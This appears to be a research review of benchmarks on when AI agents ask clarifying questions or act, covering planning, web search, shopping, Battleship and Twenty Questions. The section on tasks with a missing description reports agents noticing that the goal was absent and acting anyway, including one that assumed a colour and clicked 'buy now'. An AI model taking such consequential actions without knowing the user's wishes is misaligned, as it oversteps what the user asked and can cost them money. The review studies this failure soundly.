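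Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to choose questions as well as to score plans. The agent could vary each uncertain fact, see which ones change the best plan, and ask about those first. They haven't tested this, but a related method has worked on smaller problems. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a model chose its questions by their estimated value of information. In household planning, it satisfied users' preferences 13% to 15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models when people ask and when they act, using a version of regret that accounts for probabilities.

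### Recovering without having asked well

Every model improved after the operator rejected its plan. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, although it averaged less than one question per task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was the best possible on only 16% of tasks, compared with 28% for GPT-6.1 Sol. After revisions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was slightly ahead, at 51% to 49%.

As in the logic puzzles, a rejection shows that the agent lacks information, and here it often also shows which part of the plan failed. The agent can then repair that part without working out what to ask. The final plan is therefore a poor measure of how well a model asks questions, so Tang and colleagues base the main score on the first plan. Rejections helped much less on the 17 large tasks, where all four models still had losses of 0.77 to 0.82 after revising.

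The practical value of recovery depends on whether and when the operator notices the mistake. Rejecting a route on a screen takes a few minutes, but a van already on the road may miss its deadline. In Ask2Decide's human sessions, the software could show the operator a check of each plan against the true conditions. A busy dispatcher without that check might approve an infeasible plan.

### What people leave out of their replies

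A model that plays the operator may be more forthcoming than a person, as simulated customers were in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 airline and shop requests to one agent, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users complained less when the agent made mistakes and gave more details at the start. A person might open with "I need help with a return", while a simulated customer gives a full name, email address and order number.

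The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people in the United States on moderately difficult tasks, but less often on the hardest ones.

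For Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The sessions covered 22 of the tasks, but not the dial-a-ride task. The participants weren't experts in routing or staffing, so the software gave them the notes, the plan check and an optional hint about which note a question concerned.

People differed most from the default simulator, a model given the notes and a simple prompt, when replying to a wrong plan. They left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the default simulator. In the dial-a-ride task, a reply without the fact would be "that won't work", while a reply with it would be "vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00", which lets the agent fix the plan without asking anything.

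Tang and colleagues used these sessions to build a calibrated simulator, CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

1. Ordinary code decides at random how the operator will behave, using rates measured in the human sessions. It chooses, for example, whether to correct a wrong plan or merely reject it, and how long the reply should be.
2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about.
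3. A second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

| Measure | People | Default simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting fact left out after a wrong plan (%) | 43 | 7 | 48 |
| Average characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Final-plan loss on the 22 tasks | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Across 11 measures of how operators reply, CalOp's average distance from people was about half the default simulator's (0.213 against 0.395). This comparison probably makes CalOp look somewhat closer to people than it is, because it includes replies from the participants whose behavior set CalOp's rates. The differences in final-plan loss are well within the margin of error.

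A simulated customer can sound human and still lead to a different success rate for the agent than real customers do. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) used the human sessions from the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues to compare several ways of simulating customers. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the simulator, a method called PPol produced the conversations that a judge model found hardest to tell from human ones. But the agent's success rate with PPol differed from its rate with people by 22 percentage points, compared with 9 points when the same model simulated customers without a persona.

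CalOp may have a similar problem with first plans, which provide Ask2Decide's main score. Tang and colleagues validated CalOp against people only on final plans. In the human sessions, 32.9% of DeepSeek's first plans were infeasible, against 48.5% with the default simulator on the same 22 tasks. In a later comparison of the two simulators on 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible on 14 with the default simulator and 16 with CalOp, so calibration, if anything, moved the result further from the human one. First plans might therefore fail less often with human operators than they do in the main results, but the evidence is weak because the simulators differed by only two tasks in a single run and the two experiments used different solvers.

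One plausible reason is the rule against general questions. The researchers asked people to follow it, whereas code enforces it for CalOp. The version in the main test also has an extra check that the validation didn't include. The rule stops an agent from getting every note with one question, but it also prevents a sensible strategy, since a real dispatcher who hears "Is anything different today?" may well mention the broken-down truck.

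The choice of simulator matters much less than whether the agent has to ask. In the comparison on 24 tasks, giving DeepSeek all the notes in the first message cut its infeasible first plans to one or two with either simulator.

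## Agents that can ask about an unclear request but act instead

GLM-5.3 Flash averaged 0.6 questions per planning task, although its instructions said to ask before planning. The model may be able to ask good questions but rarely do so, or it may be bad at working out what to ask. Either could explain the low count, and forcing a model to ask can show which one does. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that search the web to answer deliberately vague questions.

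### A description that also fits baseball

Deng and colleagues built each of their 210 questions from two similar things, one famous and one obscure. The obscure one is the answer, but the question mentions only features that both share. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile, often at over 100 mph, while the other side spreads out to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game, though baseball also seems to fit. The question leaves out that players whip a plastic puck with a long rod and that defenders block it with wooden boards.

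The agent has ten turns, and in each it can search the web, question a simulated user, or answer. GPT-4o plays the user, sees only the hidden facts, and replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent therefore has to think of a feature that might differ, such as whether the players hit a ball, because it can't just ask for more details. Its prompt contains a warning that most questions have hidden complexities, an instruction to identify all missing information before answering, and a ban on asking whether a particular candidate is the answer.

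The table shows accuracy (%) for the eight models that Deng and colleagues tested in every condition.

| Model | No tools | Search only | Questions only | Search and questions | Hidden facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| o3 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
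| GLM-4.5 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 40.9 |

Six of the eight models scored between 59% and 72% when they were given the hidden facts. When models had both tools but were not given those facts, GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models in the main test, at only 13.7%, a gathering loss of 54 points.

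None of the eight models did better when they could both search and ask questions than when they could only ask, and access to search nearly halved GPT-5's accuracy. An agent can't use search to distinguish Hornussen from baseball until the user has revealed a detail that separates them, but searching uses up turns and gives the agent an alternative to asking. GLM-4.5 asked a question in only 0.25% of its turns. Two commercial research products did no better, with OpenAI Deep Research scoring 6.7% and Doubao Deep Search 10.0%.

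### Forcing the models to ask

On a sample of 50 questions, raising the limit from 5 turns to 20 increased the average number of questions GPT-5 asked from 1.1 to only 1.9. Deng and colleagues then rejected any answer until the agent had asked a minimum number of questions.

| Model | Questions asked freely | Accuracy, free choice (%) | Accuracy, at least 8 questions (%) | Accuracy, at least 10 questions (%) |
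|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.5 | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy when it had to ask at least eight clarifying questions. It was already able to ask useful ones, so a substantial part of its lost accuracy came from asking too few. Claude Sonnet 4 still got more than 80% of the test questions wrong after asking eight or more clarifying questions, which suggests that it was unable to ask good ones. GPT-4o-mini asked the most when free to choose, and forcing it to ask more didn't help.

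The sample is small, with GPT-5 gaining ten correct answers and Claude four. Claude's score also doubled, so the contrast between them is less certain than it looks. GPT-5 also stayed well below the 68% it reached when given the hidden facts. Part of that gap comes from the yes/no format. When the simulated user could reply in full sentences on the complete set, GPT-5 scored 25.7% without being forced to ask, compared with 13.7% under the yes/no rule, while Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve.

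In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, the agent asked four questions and ran three searches, but focused on features of hockey, such as sticks and an ice surface. It answered "ice hockey" with a stated confidence of 75 out of 100. Doctors call this kind of error anchoring, and more questions of the same kind would not have corrected it.

Deng and colleagues also sorted failures by cause. They attributed 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to overconfidence, meaning it answered after asking few or no questions. They attributed 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures to settling on the wrong candidate despite searching and asking. That label overstates how willing Claude was to ask, since it averaged only about one question per task. The results from forced questioning are better evidence that its questions were weak.

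### Searching again instead of asking

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested newer models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese questions. Each requires a chain of lookups, one to three of which are unclear. In one example, the agent must identify a country from its nickname, then a football team there, a Chinese player who trained with the team, the man he replaced in a league match, and finally that man's birthplace.

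The original question refers to the Netherlands as the "Land of Windmills". Tao and colleagues made the question unclear by replacing that nickname with an invented one, the "Land of Hajimi", and by giving the match date only as March or April, when the player came on as a substitute in two different matches. If the agent asks about the right missing detail, the simulated user supplies a prepared clue, such as the exact date. An agent that picks the wrong match can still find a birthplace, so nothing later in the search reveals the mistake.

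Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 43.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8%. When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguity and retested five models, accuracy rose by 26.8 to 40.2 percentage points, and Gemini reached 81.0%.

They also tried adding a reminder to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Average accuracy across ten models rose from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Gemini's rose to 53.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions after the reminder but scored about a point lower. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task and scored 12.3%, although about 95% of its questions addressed the right missing information. *iPrefBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that operate phones. They phrased their questions well but often failed to recognize when they needed to ask.

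Nine models all reached the same 146 unclear steps, which allows a comparison of how they handled them:

| What the model did at the unclear step | Steps passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4 |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5 |
| Searched more than three times and never asked | 51.9 |

Tao and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, so it has evidence that the request is unclear but doesn't ask the user. But the models chose their own approach at each step, so the harder steps may have prompted more searching, which could explain the small difference between the last two rows. The advantage of asking is much larger, though the design guarantees some of it because the user always has a clue that resolves the step.

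### Acting without a readable task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had no request to interpret. They took 400 situations from partway through real attempts at tasks in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the history of earlier actions, the current scene and the operating instructions. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to act or to ask the user a question.

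Five models responded to each situation ten times. The last column covers only the responses in which the model acted, and gives the lowest and highest rates across the three environments.

| Model | Acted, ALFWorld (%) | Acted, ScienceWorld (%) | Acted, WebShop (%) | Acknowledged the missing task but acted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 | 1–3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 92–96 |
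| Qwen3.5 Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 36–85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 44–96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 49–93 |

A model can notice that information is missing without asking for it. In WebShop, DeepSeek acknowledged the missing requirements in its reasoning text for 920 of its 960 actions and went ahead anyway. A judge model classified all 920 as actions whose suitability depended on the missing details. Qwen3.5 Plus gave a typical justification while shopping for curtains. It wrote that the user's goal was not stated, noted that it had just selected grey, assumed the user must therefore want grey, and clicked "buy now".

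GPT-5.6 Sol almost never mentioned the missing information, but this doesn't show that it failed to notice it. The text it returned had a median length of 106 characters, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek, which left little room to mention anything.

Models acted more often when the next step seemed obvious. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time in situations of this kind, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination.

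This is partly sensible, because the earlier actions were part of an attempt at a real task and so give some evidence of the goal. Opening a safe is also easy to undo. These reasons apply less well to shopping, where GPT-5.6 Sol acted 89% of the time even when an option on the page, such as size or color, still had to be chosen.

### When a guess is good enough

The usual defence of acting is that questions take up the user's time and a sensible guess is often right. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and answering a question takes 30 seconds. A question that makes the request clear is then worth asking only if the guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The threshold rises when mistakes are easy to fix and falls when an agent is about to spend money or send a message.

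In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the harm from not asking depended on what was missing. They damaged the descriptions of complete tasks and let the agent ask for the original. In ALFWorld, a damaged instruction might read "kettle shelf" instead of "put a kettle in the shelf". GPT-5.6 Sol never asked, and its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld, where the damage might remove the rule for which box to put a substance in, its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It failed 62 tasks with the damaged description that it completed with the full one, and it asked no question in 59 of those failed attempts. Across all five models and three environments, agents asked no question in 82.2% of the attempts with damaged descriptions.

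The defence also weakens the case against the models in *InteractComp*. The famous answer to its questions is always wrong, and Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking. In ordinary use, someone who describes a game like baseball usually means baseball, so the low scores exaggerate how often guessing would fail. DiscoBench gives a less extreme estimate, since models that guessed after a few searches passed 56.5% of unclear steps. But at that rate, a model would get through three unclear steps in a row only 18% of the time, if the steps were independent.

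Some requests that researchers call ambiguous may not need a clarifying question. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 6,120 short conversations that open with an unclear request. OpenAI's o3 asked for clarification in 98% of cases where the goal was vague, as in "Help me write a report", but in only 28% where the scope was unclear, as in "Tell me about quantum computing". The test counts an immediate answer to the quantum computing request as a mistake, although a general overview would satisfy many people.

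In the same test, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 78% of cases on the first turn but 56% on the third, even though the simulated user's replies had still not cleared up the request. Models also kept asking after the user refused to clarify, when they should have answered as well as possible. GPT-4.1 gave such an answer 41% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.5%.

### What needless questions cost

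Several 2026 benchmarks track when agents ask bad questions as well as when they fail to ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes longer interactions and redundant questions. *LHAW* flags agents that ask three or more questions but improve little. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) directly measured the trade-off between these two errors by giving GPT-5.4 different instructions for handling ambiguous factual questions.

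| Per conversation | No instruction | Told to clarify | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Turns | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Telling GPT-5.4 to clarify prevented about one wrong assumption for every two conversations, but it added more than two turns per conversation, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Dutta and colleagues reviewed the mistakes in 600 conversations and then wrote a tuned prompt, which raised the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions or needless questions from 32% to 39%. The simple instruction to clarify worked better for requests to draw charts, where it raised that share from 20% to 30%.

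The simulated user in this test corrects every wrong assumption, so a model loses little by guessing. But Dutta and colleagues tested every interpretation of a question equally often, so a model gained no advantage by guessing the most likely one.

In tests of agents with tools, asking more questions also helps only up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), some clarification improved success on airline and shop requests, but too much was counterproductive. In the software tasks of *Asking What Matters* (2026), success levelled off as agents asked more questions, and users could answer a smaller share of the questions.

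Requiring the strongest recent models to ask questions doesn't necessarily help them. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users rewrite 74 web tasks in their own words, often leaving out or adding requirements. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 44% of the requirements on average, compared with 69% when given the original instructions. They asked about one question per five attempts, and only 24% of their questions were about something the user had left out.

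GPT-6 Astra scored 43.4% on the rewritten tasks, and 42.1% when it was forced to ask at least one question before acting. This is compatible with the result for GPT-5 in *InteractComp*, where missing facts caused most of the failures. On the rewritten tasks, only 17% of the attempts that lost points did so solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong, which a question at the start would rarely prevent.

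An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before recommending anything. Those people were more satisfied but spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others.

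Some recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within one week. People accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged if the assistant had asked questions and 39% if it hadn't. They were most likely to miss an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. When the assistant asked questions, it also tailored its recommendations to the preferences people gave, so the experiment can't show whether the questions or the tailoring made people less watchful.

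## Battleship: when to ask and when to shoot

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses the board game Battleship to test when to ask and when to shoot. The hidden ships can lie in only so many positions, so researchers can calculate how much each question should reveal and whether asking it is better than shooting immediately. In web search or shopping, nobody can calculate a question's value exactly, because there is no list of everything the user might have in mind.

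In Collaborative Battleship, two players work together on an 8 by 8 grid that hides four ships, each two to five tiles long. The captain sees only the tiles revealed so far. On each turn, the captain either fires at a tile or asks a yes/no question, such as whether the red ship is vertical. The spotter, who sees the whole board, answers. The captain has 40 shots and a separate limit of 15 questions, and tries to sink every ship in as few shots as possible. The yes/no rule stops the captain from asking for the coordinates of all the ships.

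### 126 games between people

Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people online and put them in 21 pairs. Each pair played six games, swapping roles along the way, for a total of 126 games. Each hit earned a 20-cent bonus and each miss cost 10 cents. Captains asked an average of 8.2 questions and fired an average of 28.3 shots per game. Pairs that asked more questions also aimed better, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because careful players do both.

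The human spotters gave the right answer 92.5% of the time. About two fifths of the questions were hard to answer from the board alone because they were vague or depended on earlier moves or messages, as in "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" One spotter gave a wrong answer to be helpful, telling the captain that the orange ship was vertical when it wasn't. The captain's next shot hit the green ship.

### Allowing for wrong answers

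An answer that may be wrong teaches less than a reliable one. Suppose the spotter gives the wrong answer with probability e, and the captain thinks the true answer is yes with probability p. The captain will hear "yes" if the true answer is yes and the spotter gets it right, or if the true answer is no and the spotter gets it wrong. The total chance is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which simplifies to e + (1 − 2e)p. The expected information gain is then:

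EIG = H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e)

Here H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. The first term measures how unpredictable the spotter's reply is, and the second subtracts the unpredictability that comes only from mistakes.

Grand and colleagues set e, the chance that the spotter answers wrongly, at 0.1. A question whose true answer is equally likely to be yes or no then yields about 0.53 bits, the most that any question can yield. A question whose true answer has a 10% chance of being yes yields about 0.21 bits. With a perfectly reliable spotter, these questions would yield 1 bit and 0.47 bits respectively. If the spotter were wrong half the time, every question would yield no information.

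### The rule for asking

Bits alone can't settle whether to ask or fire, because the aim is to hit ships. Grand and colleagues therefore compare two hit chances. One is the chance that the best available shot would hit now. The other is the chance that the best shot would hit after the captain has heard the answer to the most informative question, averaged over the two possible answers. The captain asks if:

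0.95 × expected hit chance after the answer > hit chance now

The factor of 0.95 is a small discount for delay. Suppose the best tile now has a 40% chance of containing a ship, and the captain could ask a question equally likely to be answered yes or no. A yes would raise that tile's chance to 70%. A no would lower it to 10%, but another tile would then have a 40% chance. The best shot after the answer would therefore hit 55% of the time on average, or about 52% after the discount, so the captain should ask.

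Under this rule, a question is worth asking only if its answer could change where the captain fires. If the same tile would be the best target whatever the answer, asking leaves the expected hit chance unchanged, so the discount makes firing the better choice. The captain also always fires at a tile that is more than 95% likely to contain a ship, because even a guaranteed hit next turn counts as only 95%.

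The rule looks only one shot ahead, so it can undervalue a question that would be useful later. Planning over a whole game would require far more computation.

### Sampled boards and questions written as code

There are roughly a billion possible boards, too many to run every question on. Grand and colleagues' system works with a random sample of them:

1. A program generates complete boards that fit the tiles revealed so far and gives each one a weight, which stands for its probability.
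2. The language model proposes up to ten questions.
3. A language model translates each question into a short Python function that takes a board and returns yes or no. For "Is there a ship in column 5?", the function checks the eight tiles in that column.
4. The program runs each function on every sampled board. The weighted share of boards that return yes is p, which gives the question's expected information gain. The program keeps the question with the highest gain.
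5. The program applies the rule above. If it decides to fire, it picks the tile that contains a ship on the largest weighted share of boards.
6. After an answer, it multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Because of the last step, a single wrong answer doesn't rule out the true board. The language model only has to generate questions and translate them into code, while ordinary software tracks the belief.

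Code also made the models better spotters. When 15 models answered the human captains' questions directly, GPT-4o-mini was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, while o3 matched people at 92.8%. Reasoning step by step and then writing a function to compute the answer raised the models' accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's to 82.8%. On questions that were vague or depended on context, no model in any setting quite matched the human spotters' 91.9%.

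### Most of the gain came from better shots

Three models played as captain, with GPT-5 as the spotter in every game. Each version of each captain played 54 games on the boards that people had used. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. Grand and colleagues compared two captains by pairing their games on the same board. The captain that sank all the ships in fewer shots won the pairing.

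| Captain | Targeting score | Ship tiles found (%) | Questions per game | Bits per question | Wins against people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 97 | 8.2 | 0.35 | – |
| Calculated shots, no questions | 0.614 | 99 | 0 | – | 46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 63 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Llama, best of ten questions | 0.393 | 66 | 14.8 | 0.47 | 11 |
| Llama, calculated shots | 0.685 | 100 | 14.3 | 0.27 | 62 |
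| Llama, both | 0.741 | 100 | 13.9 | 0.48 | 78 |
| Llama, both plus the rule for asking | 0.764 | 100 | 15.0 | 0.49 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 86 | 14.1 | 0.30 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, both plus the rule for asking | 0.782 | 100 | 15.0 | 0.51 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 100 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 74 |
| GPT-5, both | 0.722 | 100 | 7.2 | 0.50 | 76 |

Without help, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o played much worse than people. They asked nearly all the questions they were allowed, mostly early in the game. The answers to 18.5% of Llama's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's already followed from what the captain knew, compared with 2.8% for people and 0.2% for GPT-5. GPT-5 beat the average human player on every measure in the table and sank all the ships in about 23 shots.

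With the full method, Llama's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. Not counting the spotter, the 54 games cost $1.44 to run with Llama and $143.83 with GPT-5. The human players were ordinary online recruits, so these win rates don't show that the system plays better than an expert. In MIT News' *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026), Valerio Pepe, one of the lead researchers, says that expert players remain hard for all the models to beat.

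Judging by the scores, Llama's main weakness was working out where the ships could be, even from the tiles it could see. Keeping Llama's own questions but calculating the shots raised its targeting score by 0.318, about 80% of the total improvement. Choosing the best of ten questions nearly doubled the information in each question but raised the score by only 0.026. A program that calculated its shots and never asked anything scored 0.614, far above unaided Llama and level with people. MIT's account, however, says the chief problem was that many models are bad at thinking up useful questions.

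Choosing the best question helped more when shots were calculated, because calculated shots made proper use of the answers. It added another 0.056, twice as much as it added alone. The rule for when to ask added a further 0.023.

This differs from Hx2Dx Arena, where the weakest models recovered most of their loss when they received a better interview. This may be because a patient's answer often points to a disease on its own, while an answer in Battleship is useful only when the captain combines it with everything else known about the grid.

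GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the calculations. Grand and colleagues suggest it may already do something similar internally. But GPT-5 left seven of its 15 questions unused in a typical game, although asking them would not have lowered its score. They interpret this as efficiency, since GPT-5 learned more from each question than the weaker models did. It could equally reflect the reluctance to ask that GPT-5 showed in *InteractComp*. Part of Llama's advantage over GPT-5 probably comes from asking almost twice as many questions. Running GPT-5 with the rule for asking would have tested this, but Grand and colleagues left that version out because of its cost.

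### Guess Who?

The same approach worked in an adapted version of Guess Who?, a game in which the player identifies a hidden character by asking about traits such as hair color, hats and glasses. The player had a list of 100 characters, eight yes/no questions and a single guess. Eight reliable answers can distinguish up to 256 characters, so a good player can still win if some questions split the list unevenly. The number of questions was fixed, so the rule for when to ask did not apply. Each version played 60 games, and the table shows the percentage of games won.

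| Model | Alone | Best question chosen | Guess calculated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 90.0 |

In this game, better questions helped a good deal by themselves. For GPT-4o, they seem to have helped more than calculating the guess did, though the difference is only about four games. Combining answers is easier here because the player can check each character against the list of traits one at a time. Llama still gained 25 points when a program kept track of the remaining characters, so it had been losing information without that help.

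### What if nobody can list the possibilities?

Much of the weaker models' deficit in these two games disappeared without any change to the models. The fix requires a program that can generate possible states of the world and a way to work out the answer to any question in each state. For Battleship, people wrote the board generator by hand, and Guess Who? comes with a complete list of characters. No such generator exists for hospital patients, since it would have to produce a plausible patient with an answer to every question a doctor might ask.

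Grand and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future systems could learn to generate the possible states. Yuanqi Du, a researcher in AI for chemistry who was not involved in the study, says in Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* that understanding the whole space of hypotheses is the hardest part.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tried using the language model itself as the generator. They tested the method on Twenty Questions, without telling the player which targets were possible. At each turn, the model lists about 15 candidates that fit the answers so far, such as Barack Obama and Elvis Presley if the target is a famous man born in the 20th century. It then proposes up to 15 questions and estimates, for each candidate, how likely a yes would be. The expected information gain of a question is:

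EIG = H(average chance of a yes) − average of H(chance of a yes for each candidate)

The second term again removes the unpredictability that would remain even if the player knew the target. In Battleship this was the same for every question, but here it varies. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. "Is this person European?" splits the candidates well and has a clear answer for nearly all of them, so asking it gains 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as hard to predict, but mostly because nobody knows it even for a given celebrity, so asking gains only 0.01 bits.

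Language models were poor at listing candidates. After hearing that the target was male, GPT-4o-mini produced a list that included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Models also tended to name the same few famous people. The method therefore asks for varied lists and checks each candidate against every earlier answer. It drops a candidate if the model thinks any of those answers would have had less than a 20% chance of being given for that candidate.

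The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target within 20 questions, over 100 targets in each category.

| Method | Animals (%) | Celebrities (%) | Things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| GPT-4o picks from a list of questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Full method without checking candidates | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full method | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The calculation matters as well as the lists. GPT-4o did much worse than with the full method when it had the same kind of candidates and questions but chose the question by its own judgment. It did worse still when the check on candidates was skipped, and for animals and things it fell below its unaided score, which suggests that a precise calculation based on an incoherent belief can do more harm than no calculation.

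All six models improved in every category, with gains of 16 to 72 percentage points. The average gain was about 50 points for animals and 46 for celebrities, but only 25 for things, a category that includes professions, events and mythical creatures. The models' unaided scores were about the same for celebrities and things, so the smaller gain for things suggests that the method works less well when the possibilities are harder to list. If the target never appears among the candidates, the calculation selects questions that distinguish one wrong answer from another. Generating new candidates each turn reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

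Choudhury and colleagues also tried a more open-ended task, in which the model could ask five questions to learn a person's taste before recommending ten films. The hidden state was a paragraph describing that taste, and a language model played the person and rated the recommendations. The full method still produced the best ratings, but its lead over telling the model to ask good questions was much smaller than in Twenty Questions. Choosing the question whose answer was hardest to predict gave no improvement. The questions still had to be multiple choice, because the method needs a probability for every possible answer. Free-form replies, such as a patient's rambling story, don't fit that format. *CA-BED*, another method that calculates which question to ask, is designed to handle ambiguous or partial answers.

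These calculations also take time. One set of 100 animal games took about two and a half hours with the full method and 26 minutes without it, and the calculations must be repeated for every new conversation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes an alternative in which the calculations are done once and the model is trained to imitate their results.

It is also unclear how much the strongest current models would gain. The six models in *BED-LLM* date from 2024, and GPT-5 barely benefited from similar help in Battleship. GPT-5 has more room to improve at open-ended guessing, though, since it often failed in Huang and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions.

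Lower calculated uncertainty doesn't guarantee better answers either. *BALAR* (2026) applies a similar loop to detective cases and clinical interviews, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. As it asked more questions, its calculated uncertainty kept falling, but its score on the detective cases did not rise steadily.

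## Escaping a grid seen only a few cells at a time

Unlike a Battleship captain, who can ask about any part of the board, an agent walking through a maze sees only what is near it and has to use moves to learn what lies further away. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models in WildGrid, a game of this kind that also penalizes looking.

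The player must collect three key fragments and then leave through a door. The grid is square, with a solid wall around the edge. The player sees a 5 by 5 window centered on its own cell. On each turn it can move one cell, interact with the cell in front of it, or use one of two sensing actions:

- Scan widens the window for a single step.
- Measure reveals nearby latent cells. A latent cell has no fixed content until the player measures it, when it turns at random into an ordinary tile, such as floor, a hazard or a key fragment.

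Scanning, measuring and interacting all use energy, and low energy makes actions more likely to fail. The grid also contains rule tiles. The prompt lists the possible results of interacting with one (a fragment, a hazard or empty floor), but the player has to discover what decides between them. If the player's energy is high, the tile produces a fragment half the time. If energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. Otherwise it leaves empty floor. A player who spends too much energy on scanning and measuring can therefore lose the chance of getting a fragment from a rule tile.

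The world is also unreliable. The window shows up to 20% of its cells incorrectly, up to 10% of moves fail, and hazards spread. How reliable actions are and how much energy they use can change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the player may jump to a fixed landing tile. The player's own abilities drift every 100 steps. For example, moving may become less reliable, or sensing may use more energy.

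### Paying to look

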